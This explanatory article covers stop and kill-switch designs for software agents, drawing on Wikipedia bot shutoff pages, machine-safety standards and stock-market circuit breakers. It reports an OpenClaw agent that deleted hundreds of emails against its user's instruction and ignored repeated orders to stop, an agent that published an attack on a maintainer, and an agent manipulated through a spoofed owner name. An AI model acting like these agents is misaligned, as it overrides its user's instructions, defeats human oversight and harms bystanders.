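# Stop buttons any bystander can press for deployed software agents

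## What a stop button for a software agent does

A stop button for a software agent lets a person halt a program that acts by itself. Such programs range from small bots that correct spelling on a wiki to language-model systems that write code, trade, send messages and manage accounts. They act faster than people can follow, so one mistake can repeat hundreds of times before anyone reacts. Building the button is partly an engineering problem, separate from the question of who may press it. The candidates include the people who run the agent, public officials, and anyone who sees the damage.

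In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, connected her email inbox to OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate its user's accounts and files. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it began deleting emails. In the conversation reproduced by Willison (2026), she asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, objected at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03, while it kept issuing delete commands. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. It stopped only when she killed every process on that machine, according to her messages in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

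Yue explained that the instruction to wait had worked on a small test inbox, but that the real inbox was so large that the program had to compress its record of the conversation and lost the instruction in the process.

Yue was the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it. A bystander sees or suffers what the agent does but neither runs it nor works for its operator. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for Python, was a bystander the same month. He turned down a code change from an account that appeared to be running on OpenClaw, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, as Willison (2026) recounted on 12 February. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction from its operator. The operator, who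 later came forward anonymously, had left the agent running for six days after the post went up. Shambaugh had no control that would halt the agent, and he asked the operator to shut it down.

Yue had the right to stop her agent, but for several minutes she had no working way to do so. Stop authority is the recognised right to halt an agent, as distinct from the technical ability to do so, and workplaces sometimes grant it in writing. Under the US offshore drilling rules in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, operators must give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Whoever receives the order must comply at once. Work can resume only after one designated person determines that the danger is over, and the decision to resume must be in writing. The rule is a model for a recognised right to stop, but it covers people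 who work on the platform, not bystanders.

### Pausing, halting, cutting off and undoing

"Stop" can mean several different acts, which the case of Yue's inbox illustrates. Pausing would have held the agent where it was, with its list of emails to delete intact, until someone told it to continue. Halting ends the program's run, as Yue did when she killed the processes. Someone could also have cut off the agent's access by revoking the password or digital key it used to reach the mailbox; the program might then have kept issuing delete commands, but they would have had no effect. Blocking an account means that the service the agent acts on rejects that account. Undoing means restoring the emails, which none of the other four acts does.

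Cutting off access works even on an agent that ignores what people tell it. As the law professor Oren Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, a language model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and an ordinary program that holds the account carries it out. Revoking a credential, closing the account or severing the connection stops that program whatever the model outputs. Here, a kill switch means a control that a person presses to halt the agent or cut off its access in this way.

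The reach of a stop matters as much as its kind. Network staff can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data centre's staff can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that broader measures do more collateral damage. They may still be the only option when an agent has escaped its test environment. The collateral damage is an argument for limiting the reach of a bystander's button. A control that suspends one bot's editing is much easier to entrust to strangers than one that disconnects everything the bot's operator runs.

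### The emergency stop in machine safety

Engineers settled many of these design questions long ago for factory machines. The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop function. The function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, except that it may not interfere with protective functions such as freeing a trapped person. After a stop, no start command may work on the stopped operations until a person deliberately resets the device, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

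Yue's orders to stop fell short of this because typing "stop," though a single human action, did not override anything. In Perez's account, an instruction is only one of the things that influence what the model does, however firmly the user phrases it. A chat message is therefore a request, and an emergency stop has to work whether or not the agent complies.

ISO also requires a design that lets a person decide to press the button without considering what the stop will cause. The designer must work out a safe way to stop in advance, which makes it reasonable to give the button to a bystander who knows nothing about the machine. The standard does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it treats the button only as a supplement to guards and other safeguards.

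A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories by how the machine comes to rest. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, calls an uncontrolled stop. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes in an orderly way, then cuts it when the machine stands still. Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on afterward. The robot arms described in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* also keep to their planned path while they slow in a category 2 stop. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency and rules out category 2.

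These categories have rough equivalents in software. Killing a process resembles category 0. Letting the agent finish or reverse its current step before ending the program and revoking its keys resembles category 1. A pause that leaves the program loaded and its keys valid is closer to category 2, which is a reason not to rely on a pause when harm is under way. An abrupt stop is not always the safest option. If a trading agent is killed after buying one half of a hedged position but before selling the other, its owner is exposed to the price movement the hedge should have covered. An abrupt stop can be more dangerous in a chemical plant, where cutting power in mid-reaction can release the gas the operators wanted to contain. Perez notes that plants therefore shut down in a fixed order.

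The aim in each case is a safe state, in which the halted system can be left alone without causing further harm. The comparison with machinery is weaker here, because a press stays still without power, but a halted agent may have scheduled tasks and sent instructions that other programs will still carry out.

### Missed stops and false stops

A stop arrangement can fail in two ways. A missed stop occurs when an agent that should have been halted is halted too late or not at all. A false stop is an unwarranted halt, whether accidental or deliberate, and it counts as misuse if someone does it deliberately as a prank, for gain or to do harm. Yue's case was a missed stop while her messages went unheeded. Perez cites a false stop in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because it was told to by a stranger who had changed a display name to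 match the owner's.

Measures that reduce one error tend to increase the other, because most of them affect every press alike. A password stops pranksters but also witnesses who don't have it, and a conspicuous button attracts both rescuers and pranksters. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. After an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, the authority ordered prominent signs.

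A little arithmetic shows where the balance lies. Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability p that the agent is doing harm. If it is, a halt prevents harm H; if it is not, the halt costs C. Pressing does more good than harm, on average, when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

If a missed stop does nine times as much harm as a false one, an observer should press the button whenever the chance that the agent needs stopping is above one in ten. Nine out of ten presses made at that threshold will be unnecessary, but the policy is still right. A count of false stops therefore can't show by itself that too many people have access to a button. Judging that also requires knowing how much harm each false stop did and how much the justified ones prevented.

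Design can ease the trade-off. A public log of the agent's actions helps the observer tell harmful behavior from behavior that is merely odd, which reduces both errors. A gentler stop lowers C. Some escalators have a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slows the steps gradually so that riders keep their footing, but their emergency stop still acts immediately and can throw people. A software agent that can pause and resume without losing work is easier to stop safely than an escalator, but one in the middle of a string of trades is harder.

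### What a delay costs

The harm an agent does before it halts depends on how fast it does harm and for how long:

harm before the halt = rate of harm × stopping delay

The stopping delay runs from the first harmful action to the last. It includes the time someone takes to notice the harm, decide to act and reach the control, plus the time before the halt takes effect. The formula assumes a steady rate of harm. If the rate climbs, as when an agent starts copies of itself, later minutes do more harm than earlier ones. The formula also leaves out any harm that continues after the halt.

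Machine designers use the same multiplication to place their safeguards. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the minimum distance between a safeguard and the danger as the speed of the approaching body multiplied by the system's response time, plus two further allowances. At the standard's walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a machine that takes half a second to respond needs 0.8 metres before those allowances. An operator can't put a software agent at a safe distance in that sense, but can lower the rate, for instance with a limit on deletions per minute, or shorten one of the four parts of the delay.

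In a hypothetical example, a company's agent starts sending customers wrong bills at 30 a minute. Either the company's staff or a customer can stop it, the customer by using a stop link printed on the bill.

| Part of the delay (invented figures) | Staff | Customer with a stop link |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| Deciding | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Reaching the control | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
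| Taking effect | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Stopping delay | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wrong bills sent | 600 | 150 |

The customer's advantage is mostly in spotting errors, since a wrong bill is obvious to the person who receives it. Without the link, that advantage is lost, because the customer has to write to the company and wait for someone to read the message.

The link prevents 450 wrong bills. If a false stop lasts an hour and delays 1,800 correct bills, and a late bill does one twentieth of the harm of a wrong one, each false stop does as much harm as 90 wrong bills. The link is then worth having as long as customers cause fewer than five false stops for every justified one. Other figures would give a different limit, but the link's value would still depend on the time it saves, the harm a needless halt does, and how often people press without cause.

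Yue quickly noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent. The screenshots cover three minutes of messages, and running to the computer took more time, so most of the delay after she noticed came from reaching a control that worked.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a stop is a legal and institutional practice as well as a device. In Perez's view, any arrangement for stopping must settle what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough to justify stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

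The four questions are easiest to answer for an escalator. The red button stops the whole machine, usually safely, and anyone present may press it. The evidence is a person visibly caught in the steps, and recognising the danger takes no specialist knowledge. Even so, riders walked past a trapped man in a Boston-area station in 2026 without pressing the button, so good answers to all four questions do not guarantee that somebody will act.

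AI agents do badly on every criterion in Perez's comparison. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the firm that supplies the computing can each stop only part of the system, and the other parts may keep running. The regulated firm largely judges for itself whether something is wrong, using evidence that the agent may be able to corrupt. Knowledge of the harm is split among the developer, deployer and user. These problems apply to large systems spread over many services, but many agents are simpler. Yue's agent ran on one computer within its owner's reach, and a wiki bot that works from a single account is more like the escalator than like Perez's hardest case.

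Shambaugh's position shows that the questions are separate. He knew better than anyone that the post was an attack on him, and the evidence was public, but he had no standing to order a halt and no means of carrying one out.

Existing arrangements differ widely in who holds the button. Some wiki bots check a shutoff page as they work, and anyone may edit that page to stop them. Stock exchanges partly automate the decision with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a measured value crosses a preset limit. A company that deploys AI agents can reserve the kill switch for authorised staff, and some recent legislative proposals that Feldgoise and colleagues discuss would let government officials order its use. In the arrangement Shambaugh encountered, outsiders have no button and must persuade someone who has one to press it.

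## Shutoff pages that let anyone stop a wiki bot

Wikipedia comes closest to giving everyone a stop button. Volunteers there run bots that rename categories, archive old discussions, deliver newsletters and remove vandalism. Some of these bots have a shutoff page, and anyone who can edit that page can halt the bot. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy covers the English edition, and other language editions may have their own rules. Each bot has its own account and a named operator. A volunteer committee, the Bot Approvals Group, must approve each task before the bot starts it.

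### The case for letting anyone press

Bots edit faster than people do, and each edit gets less scrutiny. The accepted limit is 20 edits a minute unless the operator has explicit approval for more. At half that rate, a bot makes 4,800 edits while its operator sleeps for eight hours. If only the operator could stop it, complaints made during that time would have to wait until the operator woke up. Administrators, experienced editors whom the community trusts with extra powers, can block a bot sooner, but Wikipedia has far fewer administrators than editors, and whoever noticed the problem would first have to find one.

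Many people, by contrast, see the damage. The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, described a study in which the median time to correct vandalism was four minutes. Patrollers who watch the log of recent changes removed most blatant vandalism within seconds. Ordinary readers and editors found the rest by chance, and some of it stayed up far longer than the median.

Those figures describe vandalism by people and apply only partly to bots. The recent changes log hides the edits of approved bots by default, so the patrollers who make the fastest corrections may never see a bot's mistakes. But a faulty bot tends to repeat its error, which gives people more chances to notice it. If each damaged page has a 1% chance of being read within the hour by someone who recognises the error, the chance that this happens on at least one of 500 damaged pages is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%.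 This calculation treats the pages as independent, so it overstates the chance if the error is hard to recognise, because it will then be hard to recognise on every page.

Wrong decisions about stopping a bot also tend to do little harm on a wiki. The software keeps every earlier version of a page, so anyone can restore what a bot has spoiled, and stopping a bot without cause usually only delays its work. If somebody needlessly stops a bot that renames categories, the categories get their new names a day later. The policy lists category renaming as work that can proceed slowly, unlike removing vandalism. In such cases the harm from a false stop, C in the earlier inequality, is close to zero, so even a slight suspicion justifies stopping the bot.

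This part of the argument is weaker for an AI agent that sends emails or sells shares, because nobody can revert those actions. Failing to stop such an agent does more lasting harm, which is a reason to let more people press the button, but stopping it mid-task can also do harm.

When a bot edits on other users' orders, the policy requires its operator to publish the name of whoever gave the order, verify that person's identity by a method that is hard to fake, and accept orders only from people with the necessary skill and knowledge. It sets no such conditions for using a stop page. The difference is sensible for ordinary wiki work, since stopping a bot by mistake leaves work undone, while a mistaken order to edit can damage any page the bot can reach.

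### How each stop works

| Stop | Who can use it | What it stops | Who restarts the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutoff page | Anyone who can edit that page | One task or the whole bot, depending on the program | The operator, or anyone if the bot keeps checking the page |
| Message on the bot's talk page | Anyone who can write there | Usually the whole bot | The operator, after reading the message |
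| Exclusion template | Anyone who can edit the affected page | The bot's work on that page | Anyone who removes the template |
| "Emergency shutoff" button | Administrators | The bot's account | An administrator, by lifting the block |
| Administrator's block | Administrators | The bot's account | An administrator, by lifting the block |

A shutoff page needs only a few lines of code:

```
for each page on the work list:
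    switch = read "User:ExampleBot/Run"
    if switch is unreadable or is not exactly "True":
        exit
    edit the page
```

The bot keeps editing only if the shutoff page contains one exact word, so replacing that word with "stop it!!" or blanking the page stops it. A bot programmed to halt only on the word "False" would keep editing after either change, so a newcomer who did not know the word could not stop it.

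Wikimedia Phabricator's *Make "stop me" feature part of the framework*, a request in the Wikipedia developers' issue tracker, describes an even simpler rule. The bot regularly checks a particular page and stops if anyone has made a new edit, whatever it says. The request was to build this into a shared framework so that other scripts could use it. Developers closed it as a duplicate of another.

The "exit" in the code also means that the bot stays off until its operator restarts it, much as the machine-safety standard requires a deliberate reset. If the program instead waits and rereads the page every minute, anyone can turn it back on by restoring the word "True". Other people can then easily undo a prank shutoff while the operator is asleep, but someone who doesn't understand the fault can also restart a bot that is still broken. The policy allows other contributors to enable a bot as well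 as disable it, but the operator remains responsible for every edit the bot makes afterwards.

Other bots stop when someone leaves a message on their talk page, the discussion page attached to the account. Wikipedia's software then marks the account as having new messages, and the bot checks for that mark as it works. This method needs no special page or instructions, since a person with a complaint would write on the talk page anyway. The operator can also learn from the message what went wrong.

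A bot that stops at every message would also stop for thank-you notes and grievances. *User:ClueBot NG*, the Wikipedia page of a bot that removes vandalism, displays awards from admirers, including pictures of batteries and motor oil. In May 2008, people wrote to an earlier ClueBot asking it to stop, and one protested that the edits in question were the truth and not vandalism.

The arrangement can also fail silently if an operator redirects a bot's talk page to their own so that complaints reach a person. A bot that still watches only its own page will miss those complaints. The ClueBots share one talk page, and if they all watched it for messages, a complaint about the bot that archives discussions would also stop the bot that removes vandalism.

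The exclusion template is much narrower. An editor adds a short tag to a page, naming specific bots or excluding them all, and any bot that supports the template skips that page. Wikipedia's user page for BsoykaBot recommends this method for keeping the bot off a single page. Exclusion suits a disagreement about one article, where stopping the bot everywhere would be excessive. It works poorly for a fault that affects thousands of pages, because someone would have to tag each one. Bots also don't have to honour the tag unless the terms of their approval require it.

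Editors can also tag a page as undergoing a major revision. Cleanup bots may respect the tag to avoid conflicting with the editor's changes. They may also ignore it once two hours have passed since the last edit, so that a forgotten tag doesn't keep them away indefinitely.

The most conspicuous control on many bots' user pages is an "emergency bot shutoff button", which leads to the form that administrators use to block an account. On the pages for ClueBot NG and BsoykaBot, the button is for administrators only, and everyone else is directed to an administrators' noticeboard, a public page for reporting problems. Both pages also list their bots as "emergency shutoff-compliant", which a newcomer could easily take to mean that anyone may shut the bot off.

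A shutoff page works only if the faulty bot reads the page and stops. If the fault is in the code that checks the page, only an administrator's block will help, because the wiki's server then rejects the account's edits. A language-model agent may even dispute the stop. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent of that name cited a kill switch in a harassment complaint.

Blocking a bot's account may not stop it, because a bot that loses its login can keep editing anonymously. The policy therefore requires new bots, and any bot that has previously edited while logged out, to use "assertion". With each edit, the bot instructs the server to reject the edit if the bot is not logged in.

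### How much damage the checking interval adds

The less often a bot reads its shutoff page, the more edits it can make after someone changes the page to stop it. If it checks before every edit, it will make at most one more. If it checks every 50 edits, it will make about 25 more on average and 50 at most. For a bot that makes 10 edits a minute, those checks are five minutes apart.

| Route, for a bot making 10 edits a minute | Time from the press or request to the last edit | Further edits |
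|---|---|---|
| Shutoff page, checked before every edit | Up to 6 seconds | 1 at most |
| Shutoff page, checked every 50 edits | 2.5 minutes on average, 5 at most | 25 on average, 50 at most |
| Noticeboard request, answered with a block after 20 minutes (invented figure) | 20 minutes | 200 |

Checking the shutoff page before every edit instead of every 50 makes little difference if nobody notices the fault for a long time. After an hour the bot has made 600 bad edits, and the more frequent checks reduce the final total by about 4%. They matter more when the person who stops the bot notices the fault within a minute or two.

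Scheduling checks by number of edits is safer than scheduling them by time. A bot that checks its shutoff page every 50 edits can make at most 50 more after someone presses stop, however fast it runs. If it checks every five minutes instead, it can make up to 50 at 10 edits a minute and 100 at 20. Checking before each edit adds one page read per edit. The policy discourages unnecessary requests, but the extra reads are worthwhile for a bot that could damage many pages.

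### What the policy requires and what it leaves to operators

Operators don't have to provide a stop that ordinary editors can use. The policy's "configuration tips" describe one as useful in some circumstances and give the example of a page whose content the bot reads. One advantage the policy mentions is that people can disable the bot without having to block it. Support for the exclusion template is also optional.

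The binding rules deal more with the operator than with the shutoff button. Before approval, the operator must show that the bot is harmless and useful and does only work the community has agreed to. The bot's user page must identify it as a bot and describe its tasks. The operator must repair any damage the bot causes and make sure somebody is willing and able to deal with messages about the bot. During a trial run, the operator reviews the bot's edits and corrects its mistakes. Bots on trial, and approved bots on all but the most urgent tasks, should run slowly enough for people to review their edits.

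These duties reduce the need for a stop button but can't replace it, because most of them apply before the fault appears or after the damage is done. The exception is the speed limit, which restricts how much harm a bot can do while people work out what is wrong.

Bots with administrators' powers face a stricter standard because they can do much more damage. Only an administrator may operate one, and someone should shut it down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. This very low threshold of evidence for stopping fits the earlier inequality, since the possible harm H is large.

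Under the policy, editors who see a bot malfunction seriously should first try its stop button, if it has one, and then discuss the problem with the operator. This order is right when a bot makes 10 or 20 edits a minute, because it would keep editing during the discussion. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, editors should ask for a block on the administrators' noticeboard and notify the operator of the request. For minor faults, the recommended first step is to contact the operator.

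Administrators may block a bot that runs without approval, departs from its approved task or breaks the policy. For unapproved bots, the policy prescribes an indefinite "soft" block, which stops the bot's account without blocking the operator's other accounts. Only an administrator can lift a block, so an operator who isn't one can't restart the bot alone. Disputes over whether a bot should be doing the work at all go to the Bot Approvals Group, which can withdraw its approval or impose new conditions.

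An open shutoff page also invites pranks, and the bot policy allows an operator to have the page protected or semi-protected. Semi-protection keeps out anonymous visitors and very new accounts. Full protection lets only administrators edit the page, so only they can use it to stop the bot. Wikipedia's general protection policy, in a version from December 2025, generally doesn't allow protecting a page purely as a precaution, and it says protection against disruption should be as brief and light as will work. Under that approach, a shutoff page would stay open until people had abused it, but the bot policy's specific permission lets a cautious operator have the page semi-protected from the start.

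### What the public record shows

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often people use shutoff pages, how many of those stops were mistaken, or how long the bots had been running before someone stopped them. Individual cases can therefore show what may go wrong, but not how often. The relevant records are public: a shutoff page's history shows who changed it and when, the block log gives the reasons for blocks, and a bot's contributions list shows its last edit. A researcher could match these records to measure how long bots took to stop, but someone would still have to judge whether each stop was warranted.

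A bystander could easily mistake a bot's approved work for damage. Wikipedia bots had spent years adding links between articles on the same subject in different languages. In 2013 Addbot, operated by Adam Shoreland of Wikimedia Deutschland, deleted these links, undoing 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days, or about five a minute, according to a text posted on GitHub by researcher Aaron Halfaker's account, halfak.

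Addbot was removing unneeded copies of links that had moved to Wikidata, a shared database that supplies them to every language edition. The text calls this a rampage and takes the lack of any stop as proof that Wikipedia had lost control of its bots. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) open their study of conflicts between bots with the same account, but reject it as a misreading. The bot policy now directs bots to add such links on Wikidata and to remove them from articles only if Wikidata already has them.

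Anyone who had halted Addbot on the evidence of its edits alone would have made an understandable false stop. The number of deletions did not show whether they were justified. To judge that, a bystander needed to know the bot's task and that the community had agreed to it. The policy requires this information on a bot's user page and in its approval request. A shutoff page is therefore better if it describes the task in a sentence and links to the approval. Bystanders to a company's AI agent rarely have anything comparable to consult, so they are more likely to make this mistake.

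In the other case, a user of the issue tracker vandalized the request for a "stop me" feature itself. At 1:05 am on 1 July 2018, the user changed the request's title to a meaningless string of characters, reopened it and marked it as high priority. A maintenance bot restored the title at 8:26 pm, about 19 hours later. No bot stopped, because the request was a ticket rather than a shutoff page. The same prank would have halted a bot at once on the kind of page the request proposed, where any edit counts as a stop, and a bot that exits would have stayed off until its operator returned. A 19-hour outage of a bot that renames categories would do little harm.

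### What it costs to halt a useful bot

Nineteen hours would matter for a bot that removes vandalism. ClueBot NG runs continually and uses machine learning to estimate how likely each edit is to be vandalism. It handles most edits in under a second, though undoing one can take 10 seconds or more. At the setting given on its user page, it catches about 40% of vandalism and wrongly flags at most 0.1% of constructive edits. An earlier setting caught about 55% but allowed a false-positive rate of 0.25%, and its operators changed it to spare more innocent editors.

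In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated the outages as natural experiments and compared the removal of bad edits with and without the bot. Reverting an edit took almost twice as long while the bot was down. A smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at first, but people and other tools caught up later.

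According to the Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), the delay arose because no other tool reverted edits as quickly when ClueBot NG was absent. Bots made the great majority of their reverts within one minute of the edit. Editors using semi-automatic tools or working by hand eventually reverted the same proportion of edits, but much more slowly.

These were breakdowns rather than button presses, but they show that vandalism would stay in view longer during a false stop of this bot. The study measured that extra time but not how many people read the vandalised pages, so it doesn't show how much readers were harmed. The researchers also didn't choose when the bot failed, so something else about those weeks may have slowed the reverts, although four separate outages make a coincidence less likely. Each outage lasted for days or weeks, so the study also provides little evidence about a false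 stop that somebody corrects within ten minutes.

Wikipedia coped with the outage because volunteers were already doing the same work as the bot and could do more of it. A company that halts an AI agent answering its customers will see a similar slowdown only if it still has staff who can answer them. If it has none, the work stops, which would be a greater disruption than the one in the outage study.

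An anti-vandalism bot is also the kind of bot that ill-intentioned people most want to stop. ClueBot NG has a shutoff page that turns it off when the content changes to "False", but its user page reserves that control for administrators. Editors whose work it wrongly undoes can instead redo the edit, remove the warning from their talk page and report the error. The bot won't revert the same person on the same page more than once a day, except on pages its operators have listed for stricter treatment. An editor can therefore usually overrule it on one article while it keeps removing vandalism from others.

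## Trading halts set off by preset rules, and the trading firm's kill switch

Stock exchanges, like ClueBot NG's operators, have to prevent people from misusing a stop for their own gain. Far more money is at stake on exchanges, and they give bystanders no stop button. Most of their halts start automatically when a price moves by a set amount. Each trading firm must also keep controls over its own programs, which may include a kill switch for its staff.

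### The case for a preset rule

One reason to use preset rules is that they can act faster than a person. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, completed about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes. If someone had pressed a stop button after ten seconds, about 15,000 trades would already have gone through. A limit built into the program's route to the market could have stopped it after the first few trades.

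The other reason is that almost everyone watching a market stands to gain or lose from a halt. An investor who holds $50 million of shares loses $500,000 if prices fall another 1%. That investor benefits from a pause to raise cash even if nothing has gone wrong, while an investor who has bet on the fall wants trading to continue. Hardly anyone profits from stopping a bot that renames wiki categories, so the argument for an open shutoff page does not apply to markets.

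Knight's case shows the conflict of interest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that the faulty orders moved share prices, giving some other traders worse prices and others better ones. Those who got better prices had a financial reason not to report the problem.

A preset rule works at the speed of the exchange's computers and has no financial stake in the market, but it responds to very little information. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, raises this problem with the Korean "sidecar", a five-minute halt on program trading, in which computers send the orders. It is hard to tell from the trigger alone whether the cause is a real disruption, a passing mismatch between two markets or the effect of one large trade. Someone watching Addbot delete links had a similar problem.

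A preset rule also needs something to measure. A trading halt can use a stock's price, and a program could count the deletions in Yue's inbox just as easily. But the attack on Shambaugh was a single blog post, so no limit on posts per hour would have stopped it.

### Halting the whole market

US exchanges halt trading in all stocks and stock options when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls far enough in a day. According to the Federal Register (2020), the US government's journal of rules and proposals, the halts are meant to slow extreme price movements when a severe decline may exhaust liquidity. Without liquidity, sellers can no longer find buyers near the last price.

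NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three thresholds for a halt, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close. Rises do not trigger halts. If the index closed at 6,000, the halts would come at 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes and the third closes the market for the day, according to *Circuit Breaker*, a glossary entry on the traders' site futures.io. From 3:25 pm only the third applies, since a later pause would leave little time to reopen before the 4 pm close.

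No orders execute during the halt. Traders can generally cancel orders they have already placed, though the details differ between exchanges. To restart trading in a stock, its home exchange collects buy and sell orders and holds an auction at the single price that lets the most shares change hands. Continuous trading then resumes. Without the auction, the first large order after the halt might meet very few others and move the price sharply.

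The first two market halts end automatically after 15 minutes, whereas a factory's emergency stop lasts until someone certifies that the danger has passed. A fixed time limit suits a halt that may not have been caused by a fault, because investors who need to sell know how long they must wait. It would not suit a faulty software agent, because the same code would do the same damage when the agent restarted.

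South Korea's exchange halts trading when the KOSPI, the country's main share index, falls by 8%, 15% and 20%. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), the first halt began after the index had been down more than 8% for over a minute. The one-minute requirement prevents a momentary bad price from triggering a halt, but it also lets trading run for another minute in a real crash. At the first two thresholds, trading stops for 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute auction. At the third, the market closes for the day.

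Exchanges rehearse these halts. In *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), NYSE reminded members of a test on 11 April 2026 and noted that certain firms must take part in at least one industry-wide test each year. A rehearsal can reveal a disconnected or forgotten control before anyone needs it.

### Price bands for single stocks

A single stock can collapse while the index hardly moves. For that case US exchanges run the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which replaced a trial of circuit breakers for single stocks, according to the SEC. The plan sets a band of permitted prices around each stock's recent average:

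price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is normally the average price over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), when the price is above $3, the band extends 5% above and below the reference price for large companies' stocks and some funds, and 10% for most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands. A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. For large companies' stocks, the band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

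The plan restricts trading before halting it. When the lowest offer to sell reaches the bottom of the band, or the highest bid reaches the top, the stock enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. If other traders take the order at that price, or its sender cancels it, trading continues. Otherwise the stock's home exchange must declare a five-minute pause, then reopens the stock by auction.

Stocks entered a limit state 97,195 times in 2025, and the exchanges declared 10,763 pauses, or about one for every nine limit states. The 15-second wait thus avoids most of the pauses an instant trigger would cause. The wait also does little harm, since nobody can trade outside the band in the meantime. An agent's operator could similarly hold back an unusual action for a few seconds while the agent's ordinary work continues.

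Pauses were 22% more frequent than in 2024 and averaged 43 per trading day. The committee concluded that the bands needed no recalibration, but its figures don't separate warranted pauses from unwarranted ones, so they don't show the rate of false stops.

Overnight trading has different rules. Major US exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for 9 pm on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, overnight trading through brokerages and banks made up 0.8% of all trading. With so few orders, a modest purchase can change a price a lot.

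The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the usual overnight price limits using the day's closing price and the last sale at 7:45 pm. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. These limits reduce the damage in a thin market, but reaching one doesn't trigger a pause. The stock's home exchange decides whether to halt trading, and may do so if, for instance, traders keep placing orders outside the limits. The exchanges then reject all orders in that stock, and trading in it stays halted until the overnight session ends.

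### The firm's own limits and kill switch

Exchanges halt trading in response to price moves, regardless of who causes them. Stopping one firm's faulty program requires shutting it down or cutting its connection to the market, and both US and EU rules make the firm responsible for doing this.

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that connect directly to an exchange, including those whose customers trade through the connection. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

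Suppose a broker has set a limit of $100 million, and its positions and waiting orders already total $98 million. If a program sends an order for $3 million, the broker's system rejects it before it reaches the exchange. An order for $1 million goes through. The system does this without anyone having to notice a problem, but it blocks only new orders. Orders already at the exchange can still execute unless someone cancels them.

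Under the EU's "kill functionality" rule, part of a 2017 European Commission regulation on algorithmic trading, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order, so staff can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest. The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. EU trading venues must have a similar function, partly so they can cancel a member's orders when its equipment has failed and it can't cancel them itself.

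Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades. If a program has already bought a billion dollars' worth of shares by mistake, the firm still owns them after the kill switch stops the program, and can lose money on them for days. A trading firm therefore reaches a safe state only when it has sold or hedged what the program bought.

| | Market-wide breaker (US) | Price band (US, daytime) | Firm's limits and kill switch |
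|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Best bid or offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | The firm's preset limits, or its staff |
| What stops | All stocks and stock options | One stock | The firm's new orders, or those of one program |
| Waiting orders | Do not execute; traders can generally cancel them | Do not execute; traders can generally cancel them | A kill switch cancels them |
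| Restart | Auction after 15 minutes, or the next trading day after a 20% fall | Auction after five minutes, or later if the exchange extends the pause | When the firm reconnects the program |

Trading firms occasionally share a stop control with an outsider. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Launches Overnight Trading Hours* describes a control on one exchange that lets a trading firm block its own orders from executing overnight. The firm may let its clearing firm, the company that settles its trades, set the same block. The clearing firm has a contract with the trading firm and may have to cover the trading firm's losses, so it has a reason to watch closely but is not fully a bystander. Companies that deploy AI agents could also give a chosen outsider a stop control, in addition to the controls their staff already use.

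### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

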